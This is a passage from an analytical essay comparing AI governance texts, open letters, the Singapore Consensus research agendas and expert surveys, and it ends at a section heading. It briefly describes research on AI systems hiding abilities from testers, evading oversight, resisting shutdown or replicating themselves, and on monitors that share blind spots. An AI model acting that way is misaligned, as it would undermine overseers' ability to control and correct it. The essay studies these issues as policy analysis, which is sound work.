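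The evidence alone does not establish this conclusion. A reader could accept the first three premises and reply that society should accept the risk for the sake of cures and economic growth. The fourth premise is also less certain than the confident request suggests, because the authors "do not know if technical work can fundamentally solve these challenges in time". They argue that more work may help because few people have worked on these problems. That is a sensible reason to try harder, but it does not justify any particular sum.

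The paper gives almost no argument for the sixth premise. It describes a third as "comparable" to what companies spend on making AI more capable, which explains why the figure might seem fair but not why it would be enough. The source cited there is a 2021 survey of unsolved safety problems. If safety's share of money were close to its share of publications, spending would have to rise between 11-fold and 33-fold to reach a third, and it isn't obvious that there are enough trained researchers to use the money well. The first five premises therefore support only "spend a lot more". The specific figure makes the request easier to check, but it is the part with the least evidence.

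The 2026 paper's proposal for mandatory reporting relies on evidence in a different way:

1. AI does a fast-growing share of AI research at leading companies. (Finding, mostly from the companies' own figures)
2. This could set off an intelligence explosion, which might do great harm and leave governments little time to react. (Finding about a possibility, on preliminary evidence)
3. Much of the data that would show one coming exists only inside the companies, and current laws do not adequately require them to report it. (Finding)
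4. Governments could collect the right data and act on it in time. (Judgement of feasibility)
5. An earlier warning is worth the cost to companies and the risk that officials misuse or leak what they learn. (Value judgement)
6. So governments should require companies to report this data.

Again, the evidence alone doesn't establish the conclusion. Someone who trusts companies more than governments could accept the three findings and reject the fifth premise. Someone else might doubt the fourth, since a government would have to recognise an explosion that the authors can't yet define. But the gap between the two is smaller than in the *Science* argument. The conclusion doesn't depend on an explosion being likely, and the reports would help to show whether it is. To estimate $r$ better, for instance, economists need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments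 and running AI systems, information that the companies have but economists mostly lack at the moment.

The sixth line is stronger than the paper's actual conclusion, which is that policymakers "should consider requiring" such reports. This weaker conclusion doesn't need the fourth and fifth premises, because policymakers would themselves be considering whether the scheme would work and whether it is worth the cost. It needs only the modest value judgement that a possible catastrophe deserves some official attention, so the evidence is very nearly enough to support it. However, a government could follow this advice by holding one meeting and deciding against reporting.

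The *Science* authors made the opposite choice. They committed themselves to a figure and so gave opponents something to attack.

### What the signatures commit people to

The three company scientists attracted much of the attention. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Clark co-founded Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, though the paper lists the scientists' employers beside their names, which could give the impression that the companies agree. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026).

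The paper's affiliations are also incomplete. It lists Dawn Song under the University of California, Berkeley, but Stan noted, citing the Wall Street Journal, that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research. Korinek is listed under both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. The *Science* paper disclosed more about its authors' outside interests, including companies some of them had founded.

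Pachocki wrote in a personal capacity, so his signature is evidence that he thinks governments should urgently find out what companies like his are doing, but not that OpenAI would support a law requiring this. The paper also includes no statement on whether every author agrees with every point. This hardly matters for the broad priorities, since anyone who rejected them would presumably not have signed, but it matters more for the individual options. For example, readers can't tell from the paper whether Pachocki would accept a speed limit on OpenAI's models.

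Readers might also wonder about the companies' motives, since the company authors have a conflict of interest. A warning that AI may soon improve itself beyond human understanding flatters the firms that build it, and established firms can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than new ones. But company insiders are also best placed to see how much research AI now does, and a paper by professors alone would have invited the complaint that they were out of touch.

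### The same people in both kinds of document

The 2026 paper has 22 authors, six of whom also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Hinton, Davidson, Sam Manning, Girish Sastry and Sören Mindermann). The *Science* paper has 25, six of whom contributed to the report (Bengio, Hinton, Mindermann, Yao, Zhang and Russell). Seven people co-wrote both papers, but only Bengio, Hinton and Mindermann also contributed to the report. Mindermann is listed last in all three, a position that scientists often reserve for someone who led the work.

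Davidson, Manning and Sastry are more informative cases than Hinton, because they were among the roughly 30 people who wrote the Report, while he only advised on it. The Report, published in February 2026, makes no specific policy recommendations. Less than eight months later, the three told policymakers to act urgently. The two texts don't conflict, so the three needn't have changed their minds, though they may have become more worried after the break-in at Hugging Face that summer.

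Chan and colleagues cite both kinds of document, the International AI Safety Report and the *Science* paper, in one footnote to support their statement that a loss of control could lead, at the extreme, to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". The *Science* paper asserts this possibility in the same words, but the Report only records that some experts believe it. The footnote doesn't show this difference, so a reader who doesn't look up both sources could conclude that the whole group behind the Report had issued the warning.

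### Bengio as chair and Bengio as researcher

Bengio distinguishes between speaking as chair of the 2026 Report and speaking as a researcher. In an interview with Transformer about the Report, he described the evidence in his role as chair. Speaking explicitly as a researcher, he then said it was in countries' "rational interest" to end up with an international agreement, and compared this with the management of nuclear risks. The Report contains no such advice. When asked whether researchers would work out how to align AI with human intentions in time, he answered, again as a researcher, "I really don't know."

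He presumably has the same beliefs in both roles, so different beliefs can't easily explain why he writes both kinds of document. Otherwise his texts should contradict each other about the facts, and on the main points they don't. In *Science*, he and his co-authors wrote that nobody knows for certain how AI will develop, and the Report he chairs describes the evidence on loss of control as inconclusive.

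The Report and the *Science* paper differ over what to do about the uncertainty. The Report sets out the evidence dilemma without resolving it. Bengio and colleagues resolved it in one sentence in *Science*, writing that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". The interim edition of the Report came out on Friday 17 May 2024 and the paper the following Monday, so it's hard to believe that Bengio had changed his mind in between. His mandate as chair of the Report ruled out recommendations, but he was free to make them in the paper.

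The mandate probably affects the Report's content and wording, as well as stopping Bengio from adding a recommendation at the end. As chair, he has to present the reasons of people he disagrees with and choose wording that a large, divided group can accept. The Report is therefore not simply his own opinion with the advice removed, and it may sound calmer than he feels. He told Transformer that too few people pay attention to how politicians or companies could use AI to entrench their power, and in September he co-signed a paper that treats this as one of three main dangers.

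Sceptics can also ask whether his advocacy affects the Report. He has publicly called for strict rules, and he has ultimate responsibility for a text that isn't supposed to favour any. Saying which role he is speaking in helps listeners interpret his remarks, but it can't show that his worries as a researcher never influence what he emphasises as chair. The better safeguard is that many other people write and review the Report.

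The two documents allowed their contributors to say different things, which explains how the same person could appear on both lists, but probably not why the lists differ. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is a fantasy can advise the International AI Safety Report and have her doubts recorded in it. She would have no reason to sign the 2026 paper, whose first priority assumes that the possibility deserves urgent attention. The people who signed the paper are therefore probably more worried on average than the Report's contributors. HotNews noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the paper, but did not report whether anyone had asked him to.

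## Short public statements with many signatures

Two months before the 2026 paper appeared, three of its authors, Pachocki, Clark and Song, signed a much shorter text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), along with more than a thousand other employees of AI companies. It is the latest of four well-known public statements on AI risk since 2023. Each makes its request in a sentence or two, so the drafters needed wording that people with quite different views could accept, and they achieved this in four different ways.

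### A priority without an act

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories that day, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The statement's page also lists Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and a US congressman, but as of January 2026 it gave no total.

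The sentence states a priority without estimating the risk, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it along with someone who puts it at 50%. It also doesn't specify any action, so Altman could sign it and go on building AI, and a person who wanted him to stop could sign it too. Although it contains a "should", it has none of the four marks of guidance.

The organisers hoped to "open up discussion" and to create common knowledge, meaning that people who worried about extreme risks would learn how many others did, and would know that the others had learned it too. A list of names can serve both aims without proposing a policy, so the omission is not a serious failing.

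### A deadline for governments

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It therefore specifies an actor, an action and a deadline, which is more than most of the IDAIS requests do. But it does not set any red lines itself. The organisers write that they do not focus on endorsing specific ones and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Their examples range from AI control of nuclear launches to social scoring, and for self-replication they cite the Beijing red lines. Someone who mainly fears lethal autonomous weapons and someone who mainly fears losing control of AI can therefore both sign, each expecting the final list to include their own red line.

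The deadline also makes the call sound firm at little cost to most signatories, because it is governments that would miss it.

The call asks for an agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026, and that deadline will almost certainly be missed. For the same date, the organisers themselves suggested only a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement by a group of willing countries launching them. On that plan, talks would only be starting when the agreement was due.

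There was no sign of even that by early December. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that on 24 November Guterres urged countries to set up safeguards within a year, a timetable that ran well past the deadline. An Axios article of 2 December, reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), found "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had publicly called for oversight. The British prime minister was still calling for a global pact on human control of AI. American companies had signed an accord at the White House in September, but Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described it as a promise to "self-police", and it was not an agreement between governments.

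Countries held talks in Geneva that November on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the forum can act only if every member state agrees. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the countries settled for two more years of discussion without committing to binding rules.

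People who disagree with a petition can simply not sign it, and the organisers publish only the names of those who do, whereas in Geneva a single country could block the text. A long list of eminent signatories is therefore poor evidence that governments are close to agreeing, even though the organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" among states. The organisers also point out that coalitions of smaller countries have banned landmines without the largest military powers. Smaller countries could still take that route after 2026, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most developers of frontier AI.

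The organisers report that they have spoken to diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops, and that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at each one. "Independently" may be too strong, since the same campaign convened all six workshops. It is also much easier to agree that cyberattacks belong on the list than to agree where to draw the line, as the Beijing wording on "serious" losses showed.

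### A ban until scientists agree

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want the prohibition not to be lifted until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

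The signatories are a mixed group. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, alongside Harry and Hinton. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

A prohibition is the strongest request in any of the four texts, and the conditions make it easier to accept. The ban can end only once both conditions are met, but the wording does not require it to end then. People who hope superintelligence will one day cure diseases can therefore sign, and so can people who never want it built.

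This demand for action depends on a descriptive consensus that doesn't exist yet, so scientific disagreement bears on policy here in a way it doesn't in an evidence review. Bengio and colleagues' finding that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" doesn't imply any policy by itself, but it would be a reason to keep the ban in place if the ban were law.

The signatories do not say who could declare the consensus. The International AI Safety Report is a poor candidate because its writers collect views that, according to their own disclaimer, they do not necessarily share. The UN panel speaks of a "broad consensus", but a finding that ended a worldwide ban would hardly be neutral about policy, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to pressure the panel's 40 members. Bommasani's proposal for consensus-building at NeurIPS comes closest to what is needed, but someone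 would still have to decide whose agreement counts. AI researchers understand the systems best, but many work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, and people who study industrial accidents or arms control may know more about how safety measures fail.

Any such body would also need a test, and a headcount will not do by itself. Suppose that 90% of experts see no risk in a project and the other 10% see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Most people would call 90% a broad consensus. Yet the average estimate of the risk is

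$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

or one in a hundred, which is very high for a catastrophe. The test would have to take account of how worried the dissenters are as well as how many there are.

The wording makes the test harder still by requiring the experts to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it could be. A laboratory might show that a method of control works, but whether every company and army would use it depends on law, competition and espionage, which computer scientists have no special knowledge of.

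To be confident that superintelligence is controllable, scientists would ideally study a superintelligent system, but the ban forbids developing one. They would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. A critic could fairly say that this makes the ban effectively permanent. A supporter could answer that nobody should build a superintelligent system to find out whether it is dangerous, and that engineers often establish a good deal about a design before they build it. Who is right depends on how well results from weaker systems apply to much stronger ones, which experts also dispute.

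Finally, "safely" is partly a value judgement. The public buy-in condition could help if legislatures set the highest acceptable risk and scientists only judged whether a project stayed below it. A workable rule might have a panel, appointed in advance, publish each member's risk estimate, and keep the ban in force while more than one in twenty estimates exceeded the limit. But people would argue about every number in that rule, and tens of thousands of them seem unlikely to sign it.

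### An option instead of a slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Employees released the statement on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, with support from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to Allwork.Space (2026).

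The signatories want the means to slow down but do not ask anybody to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and would have been less likely to do so if it had committed them to stopping anything.

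*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the fullest account of why the wording worked. He credits the drafters with separating preparation from action, choosing "pace" over "pause" or "shutdown", and not spelling out the threat to human survival. A person could sign without thinking the time to act had come.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, thought the statement was too soft. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he objects to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects that ordinary readers will think of models breaking out of test environments, while some signatories mean machines that displace humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defends it, because the statement would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop".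 Both men want more than the statement asks for, and they disagree only about whether the extra signatures justified the vaguer wording.

### What the signatories think should happen next

The signatories' published comments show how much that wording covers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces in full the 70 comments published by the evening of the launch.

Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but he wants the option to slow down if it becomes dangerous. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see that does not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Danny Sawyer of Google worries that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned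 attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

Some signatories mean different things by slowing down. Grace Atwood of Anthropic takes slowing down to mean moving more of the industry's capacity into safety, not doing less research. Lauren Deason of Meta signed while noting that "much more clarity" was needed about what the ability to pace AI development means.

The signatories also disagree about who should be in charge. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic considers the risks too serious for voluntary commitments and wants binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture, where established firms shape the rules to suit themselves, and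 is wary of what governments might do with AI. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, insists that the United States keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance.

People can agree on a measure for different reasons, which legal theorists call an incompletely theorised agreement. These signatories differ more than that, because they agree on preparing for a measure but disagree about the measure itself. A concrete proposal would probably divide them. On 30 November, Amodei, who had also signed, suggested that Congress consider mandatory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", Ya Libnan reported. Surraco would presumably welcome such a law, while Krisciunas might share Sacks's objection.

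In her comment, Song supports building the tools, but writes that deciding whether to use them would require "broad international consensus". She therefore requires agreement before AI is slowed down, whereas the Superintelligence statement requires it before superintelligence is built. While experts and governments remain divided, development can continue under her rule but not, at least for superintelligence, under the statement's. A call to wait for consensus therefore indicates little about how cautious a policy is unless it specifies what happens in the meantime.

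The comments show the range of views but not how common each one is. Only about 6% of the signatories had written one by then, and people with strong or unusual opinions were probably more likely to comment.

### Why the totals do not compare

| Statement | Latest count | Who signs | Marks of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk | Over 300 (30 May 2023) | Experts and public figures | None |
| Red Lines | Over 300 people and 90 organisations (30 July 2026) | People and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", after review | Actor, act, date |
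| Superintelligence | 71,390 (26 July 2026) | The general public as well as prominent figures | Act, threshold |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,386 (19 September 2026) | Employees of frontier AI companies | Actor, act |

The Superintelligence statement has more than 200 times as many individual names as the Red Lines call, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more popular a ban is, because the two lists have different rules for who can sign. Members of the public can sign the Superintelligence statement, and its total includes 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Red Lines organisers accept only signatories of some standing and check each submission, so their list would be short even if public support were broad. They also do not publish how many people they approached or how many declined.

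Turning a signature count into a measure of opinion requires knowing how many people could have signed. Only *Pacing the Frontier* allows even a rough estimate. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, divided launch-day signatures by staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because he counted signatories from all of Google, including an executive in its cloud business. The employees who didn't sign, at least 90% at each company, may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the text. Nearly a quarter of those who signed at launch withheld their names from the public list, which suggests that signing felt risky to some.

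Growth in a total is also hard to interpret. The Red Lines call had over 200 individual backers at its launch, according to the OECD, and has gained about a hundred since. *Pacing the Frontier* went from 1,134 signatures to 1,386 in less than eight weeks. Publicity alone could explain both increases, and because people rarely ask to be removed, a total will tend to keep rising even if opinion turns against the statement. The four totals can't be added together to find the size of the movement, because Song and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, each appear on at least three of the lists.

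## The Singapore Consensus and agreement on what to research

*Pacing the Frontier* calls for tools that would let the world slow AI development, but researchers have yet to invent or finish several of them. A different group, of more than 100 scientists, officials and company employees, met in Singapore in April 2025 to try to agree on what research AI safety needs. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) published the outcome as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. After a second meeting, Casper and Mindermann (2026), with Oskar Galeev as a third lead writer, published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in July 2026.

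Both editions mostly recommend research. A recommendation to find out whether models can hide their abilities from testers is prescriptive, because it assumes that the answer is worth the effort of finding it. But a reader can accept it more easily than a red line, because she need not believe that models do hide their abilities or favour any particular rule for models that do.

### The contributors and what they agreed to

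A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell, Song and Zhang, prepared the first draft in 2025. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies, universities and government institutes. The participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds.

The 2025 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, people from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The 2026 list adds people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Neither list includes anyone from a US federal agency. All four conveners of the first IDAIS meeting sit on the new steering committee. Two of the five writing coordinators in 2025 worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, an agency of the host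 government, Singapore.

Contributors take part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Tegmark and colleagues describe the people listed as conference participants who contributed to the process, and the text as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Neither edition claims that every contributor endorses every priority. The hosts go further in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post on the OECD's AI site, writing that the Consensus reflects the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts". Casper and Mindermann are more careful, and acknowledge in their conclusion that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research.

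### Assessment, development and control

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus divides the research into three parts. One is risk assessment, which for an AI agent that handles a company's email would mean estimating how likely the agent is to cause harm, and how much. One method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without the AI system.

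Research on development covers how to specify what the agent should do, build it and verify that it works as specified. Research on control covers how to monitor the agent once it exists and intervene when it misbehaves, for example by blocking an email or shutting the agent down. The boundary between the two depends on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons could be part of the system's design or a control placed around it.

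The scheme is based on layered safeguards, or defence in depth. The 2026 edition adds a fourth part, societal resilience, which had been a short subsection under control. Casper and Mindermann explain that the growing number of incidents shows prevention alone is not enough. The new part includes research on responding to incidents and helping defenders repair vulnerable software faster.

### Loss of control as a research problem

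Tegmark and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control implausible and others consider it likely. They treat this disagreement as a reason for research, which could provide "more evidence and consensus".

The Singapore Consensus divides the problem into questions that researchers can study separately. One is whether AI systems have the abilities needed to undermine control, such as evading oversight, obtaining money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. Another is how often, and why, systems use those abilities against their developers' wishes. It also suggests estimating the probability that each of the most promising control strategies would work. An MIT group that includes Max Tegmark has outlined such a programme for nested oversight, in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones.

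Researchers would also have to estimate how well several strategies work together. Suppose that a developer has three monitoring systems, each of which misses one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same action is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. But if they share a blind spot, perhaps because all three are versions of the same model, that chance could be as high as one in ten. The developer can't tell which figure is closer by testing each system separately, so somebody has to measure how often they fail together.

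The 2026 edition draws on more experiments, including studies of models that replicate themselves or resist shutdown. Casper and Mindermann present these as early evidence about component abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. They also consider the risk of people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents, and call assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

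However, they replace the 2025 passage on expert disagreement with a statement that scientists have "credible fears" of AI systems soon spreading through computer networks like an invasive species, in pursuit of their own goals. Someone who read only this section would not learn that some experts find loss of control implausible, although the International AI Safety Report still recorded wide disagreement in February 2026. The change makes a stronger case for funding the research but gives a less complete picture of what experts think.

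### Why rivals might share the work

Both editions of the Consensus argue that AI companies and countries have "areas of mutual interest", where they can share research without losing much competitive advantage. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. Examples in AI include incident records and, from 2026, a shared filter that removes child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols from training data, on the grounds that no developer benefits from having either in its data.

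The Singapore Consensus bases this on the claim that "no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur or malicious actors are enabled". That is too strong, because a company can win customers when a competitor's product fails, and a government that hacks its rivals may want to keep a new method of attack to itself. Casper and Mindermann argue more convincingly that a few prominent incidents anywhere could turn people against AI everywhere. Even a company that gains from a competitor's small failures would then have a reason to help prevent large ones.

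As evidence, both editions cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Bengio and Sören Mindermann. Its best precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

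Bucknall and colleagues also describe the risks of joint safety research. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let one side plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. The Singapore Consensus cites them for a list that also includes "risk evaluations", but Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing a model's knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons can involve information that matters to national security. Tegmark and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They think a country might want to tell others that a new system is dangerous, but that methods for drawing out more of its dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

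The case for sharing is weakest where safety research also improves capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also improves performance, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. A country that shared such a technique would help its rival build a better product as well as a safer one, whereas sharing an aircraft accident report usually helps only with safety.

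In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether chat models that rank high on capability also rank high on various safety tests. They measured the capability of 26 models by combining 12 capability tests into a single score, using the weighting that spread the models furthest apart. This score had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, a test of whether chatbots answer the way people prefer, which was higher than the average correlation of 0.675 among the capability tests themselves. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by building a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

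The study shows that some safety tests largely measure capability, but not that most safety research increases capability. MT-Bench is also fairly easy to criticise as a safety test, since it measures helpfulness more than the prevention of harm. Still, rivals who wanted to share only "pure" safety work would need a way to recognise it, and test scores will not always provide one.

Casper and Mindermann cite the study when discussing methods for overseeing highly capable AI. They warn that developers could use such methods to build systems that humans can't reliably monitor. So the aircraft comparison works quite well for incident records and data filters, but poorly for research on overseeing very advanced systems, which matters most if loss of control is a serious danger.

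### The 2026 edition and policy

Singapore's AI safety institute called the first edition "a living document" (Singapore AISI, 2025). The second edition adds a fourth part and removes the main report's entries on off-switches and on corrigibility, which means designing agents that let an authorised person change their goals or shut them down. "Interruptibility" is instead one of ten principles in a companion report on how companies should manage AI agents.

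The new edition also sorts the research into seven policy areas. Casper and Mindermann introduce these areas by calling the Consensus "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document". They say the new arrangement is meant "to inform research funding, standards development, and international coordination". The same pages have the running title "Implications for policymakers".

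Most of the items are research covered elsewhere in the report, with section numbers so that an official can look it up. But some "research priorities" are measures that a government or company would have to adopt, as these examples from five of the areas show.

| Policy area | Research task | Measure to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of AI's ability to carry out attacks | Shared reporting of serious incidents |
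| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much a model helps an attacker | Screening of commercial DNA orders worldwide |
| Child safety | Ways to remove "nudification" abilities that survive later changes to a model | Common standards for labelling AI-generated content |
| Mental health | Trials of how AI systems affect users | Company procedures for escalating concerns |
| Loss of control | Tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested | Ways for authorities to know how companies use advanced models internally |

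Research could improve the screening of DNA orders, but screening protects people only if companies do it, and the IDAIS signatories in London asked governments to make it mandatory. In child safety, more research would not remove the obstacles of standardisation and adoption. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge in the section on that topic that these are among the main obstacles and that the science is comparatively mature.

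The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus comes closest to policy advice in its conclusion, which says that technical solutions need "robust policies" alongside them. It asks policymakers to set up ways for frontier developers to report more about their work, so that researchers have better evidence, and it argues that an adversarial race between global powers serves no country's population. A reader could accept every research priority in the document and still reject that last claim. The 2026 edition is therefore closer to policy advice than its predecessor, despite its statement of purpose. It still proposes no particular law and officially excludes policy research from its scope.

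The Singapore Consensus also admits that a lack of science may not be the main problem. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives weren't enough to make companies act. This is a serious limitation for a document that mostly recommends research.

### What a research funder would learn

The 2026 edition gives AI safety funders plenty of ideas but little help in choosing between them. Its seven policy areas contain about 35 items in no order of importance. In the executive summary, Casper and Mindermann call three priorities "critical", covering misuse, open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) and AI systems that resist oversight. These priorities are so broad that they include much of the report.

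The lack of a ranking probably made agreement easier. If two contributors disagree about what matters most, an unranked agenda can include both suggestions, whereas a statement about a ban must either call for one or not. The drawback is that nobody had to give up a favourite project for a better one. Some disagreement is still visible in the Singapore Consensus, which includes methods by which AI systems oversee more capable ones but warns in the same section that they "may exacerbate risks".

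Most items have only one of the four marks of guidance, an act. The Consensus sometimes mentions companies or governments, but it doesn't assign projects to particular institutions. The *Science* paper asked for a third of AI research budgets, while neither edition of the Consensus specifies a sum or a share. The nearest thing to a date is a remark that better tests for dangerous abilities "may be critical on the timescale of several months". A funder would learn more from the descriptions of individual problems. For instance, Casper and Mindermann report that the best methods for permanently removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining. A funder can use that figure to check whether a researcher's new method does better.

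Governments carry out some joint work of the kind the Consensus recommends. On the page where it published the 2026 edition, Singapore AISI also describes a test it ran with its South Korean counterpart to see whether AI agents can complete routine office tasks without leaking data. The Consensus may not have prompted this test, because such tests began before its first edition. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, mention an earlier joint exercise by the American and British institutes.

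## Why experts can agree on measures while disagreeing about the risk

The Singapore Consensus sets out a research programme that its contributors could support without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Surveys test agreement more strictly than agendas or petitions do, because they also count the people who disagree. Researchers can also use a survey to ask the same person how likely a disaster is and what should be done about it.

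Few researchers have asked experts about both the risk and the measures they support. In the studies that come closest, experts with very different forecasts often support the same measure, but some who share a concern disagree about how to address it.

### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they disagreed about when it would happen, and in 16 of the interviews the researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

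Participants disagreed about red lines for automated research, and even supporters saw problems with them. A regulator needs something she can measure, such as a benchmark score, but one participant warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without unjustifiable surveillance. A red line could also come too early and block useful work, or too late to help. Someone who thinks the risk is enormous can raise all of these objections, because they are about whether a red line would work and what harm it would do.

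Transparency was more popular. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that "almost all" participants favoured transparency measures, such as making companies report how far they have automated their research. In their results, they count only five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. Both statements can be true, because a person can favour reporting without preferring it to thresholds. But they give no count for "almost all", so it is weaker evidence than the 20 out of 25.

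### Fifty statements from 2023

An older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), found much more agreement. The researchers invited 92 experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one replied in April and May 2023, about half of them from companies trying to build AGI. They rated 50 statements about what such companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

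On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and only 4.6% disagreed. About 98% wanted companies to assess risks before deploying a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit it. The statement that companies should notify one another before deploying powerful models had the lowest average score, 0.4. The most respondents, 16.2%, disagreed that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing one.

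Company staff agreed with the statements more than academics did overall, averaging 1.54 against 1.16. But they agreed less than others did with some measures that would restrict their employers. They rated pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities at 1.4, while the other respondents rated it at 1.9. They rated notifying a government before deployment at 0.5, while academics rated it at 1.5. The groups were small and neither difference is statistically significant, so this is only a hint that people notice a measure's drawbacks more when the drawbacks affect them.

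### How far the forecasts spread

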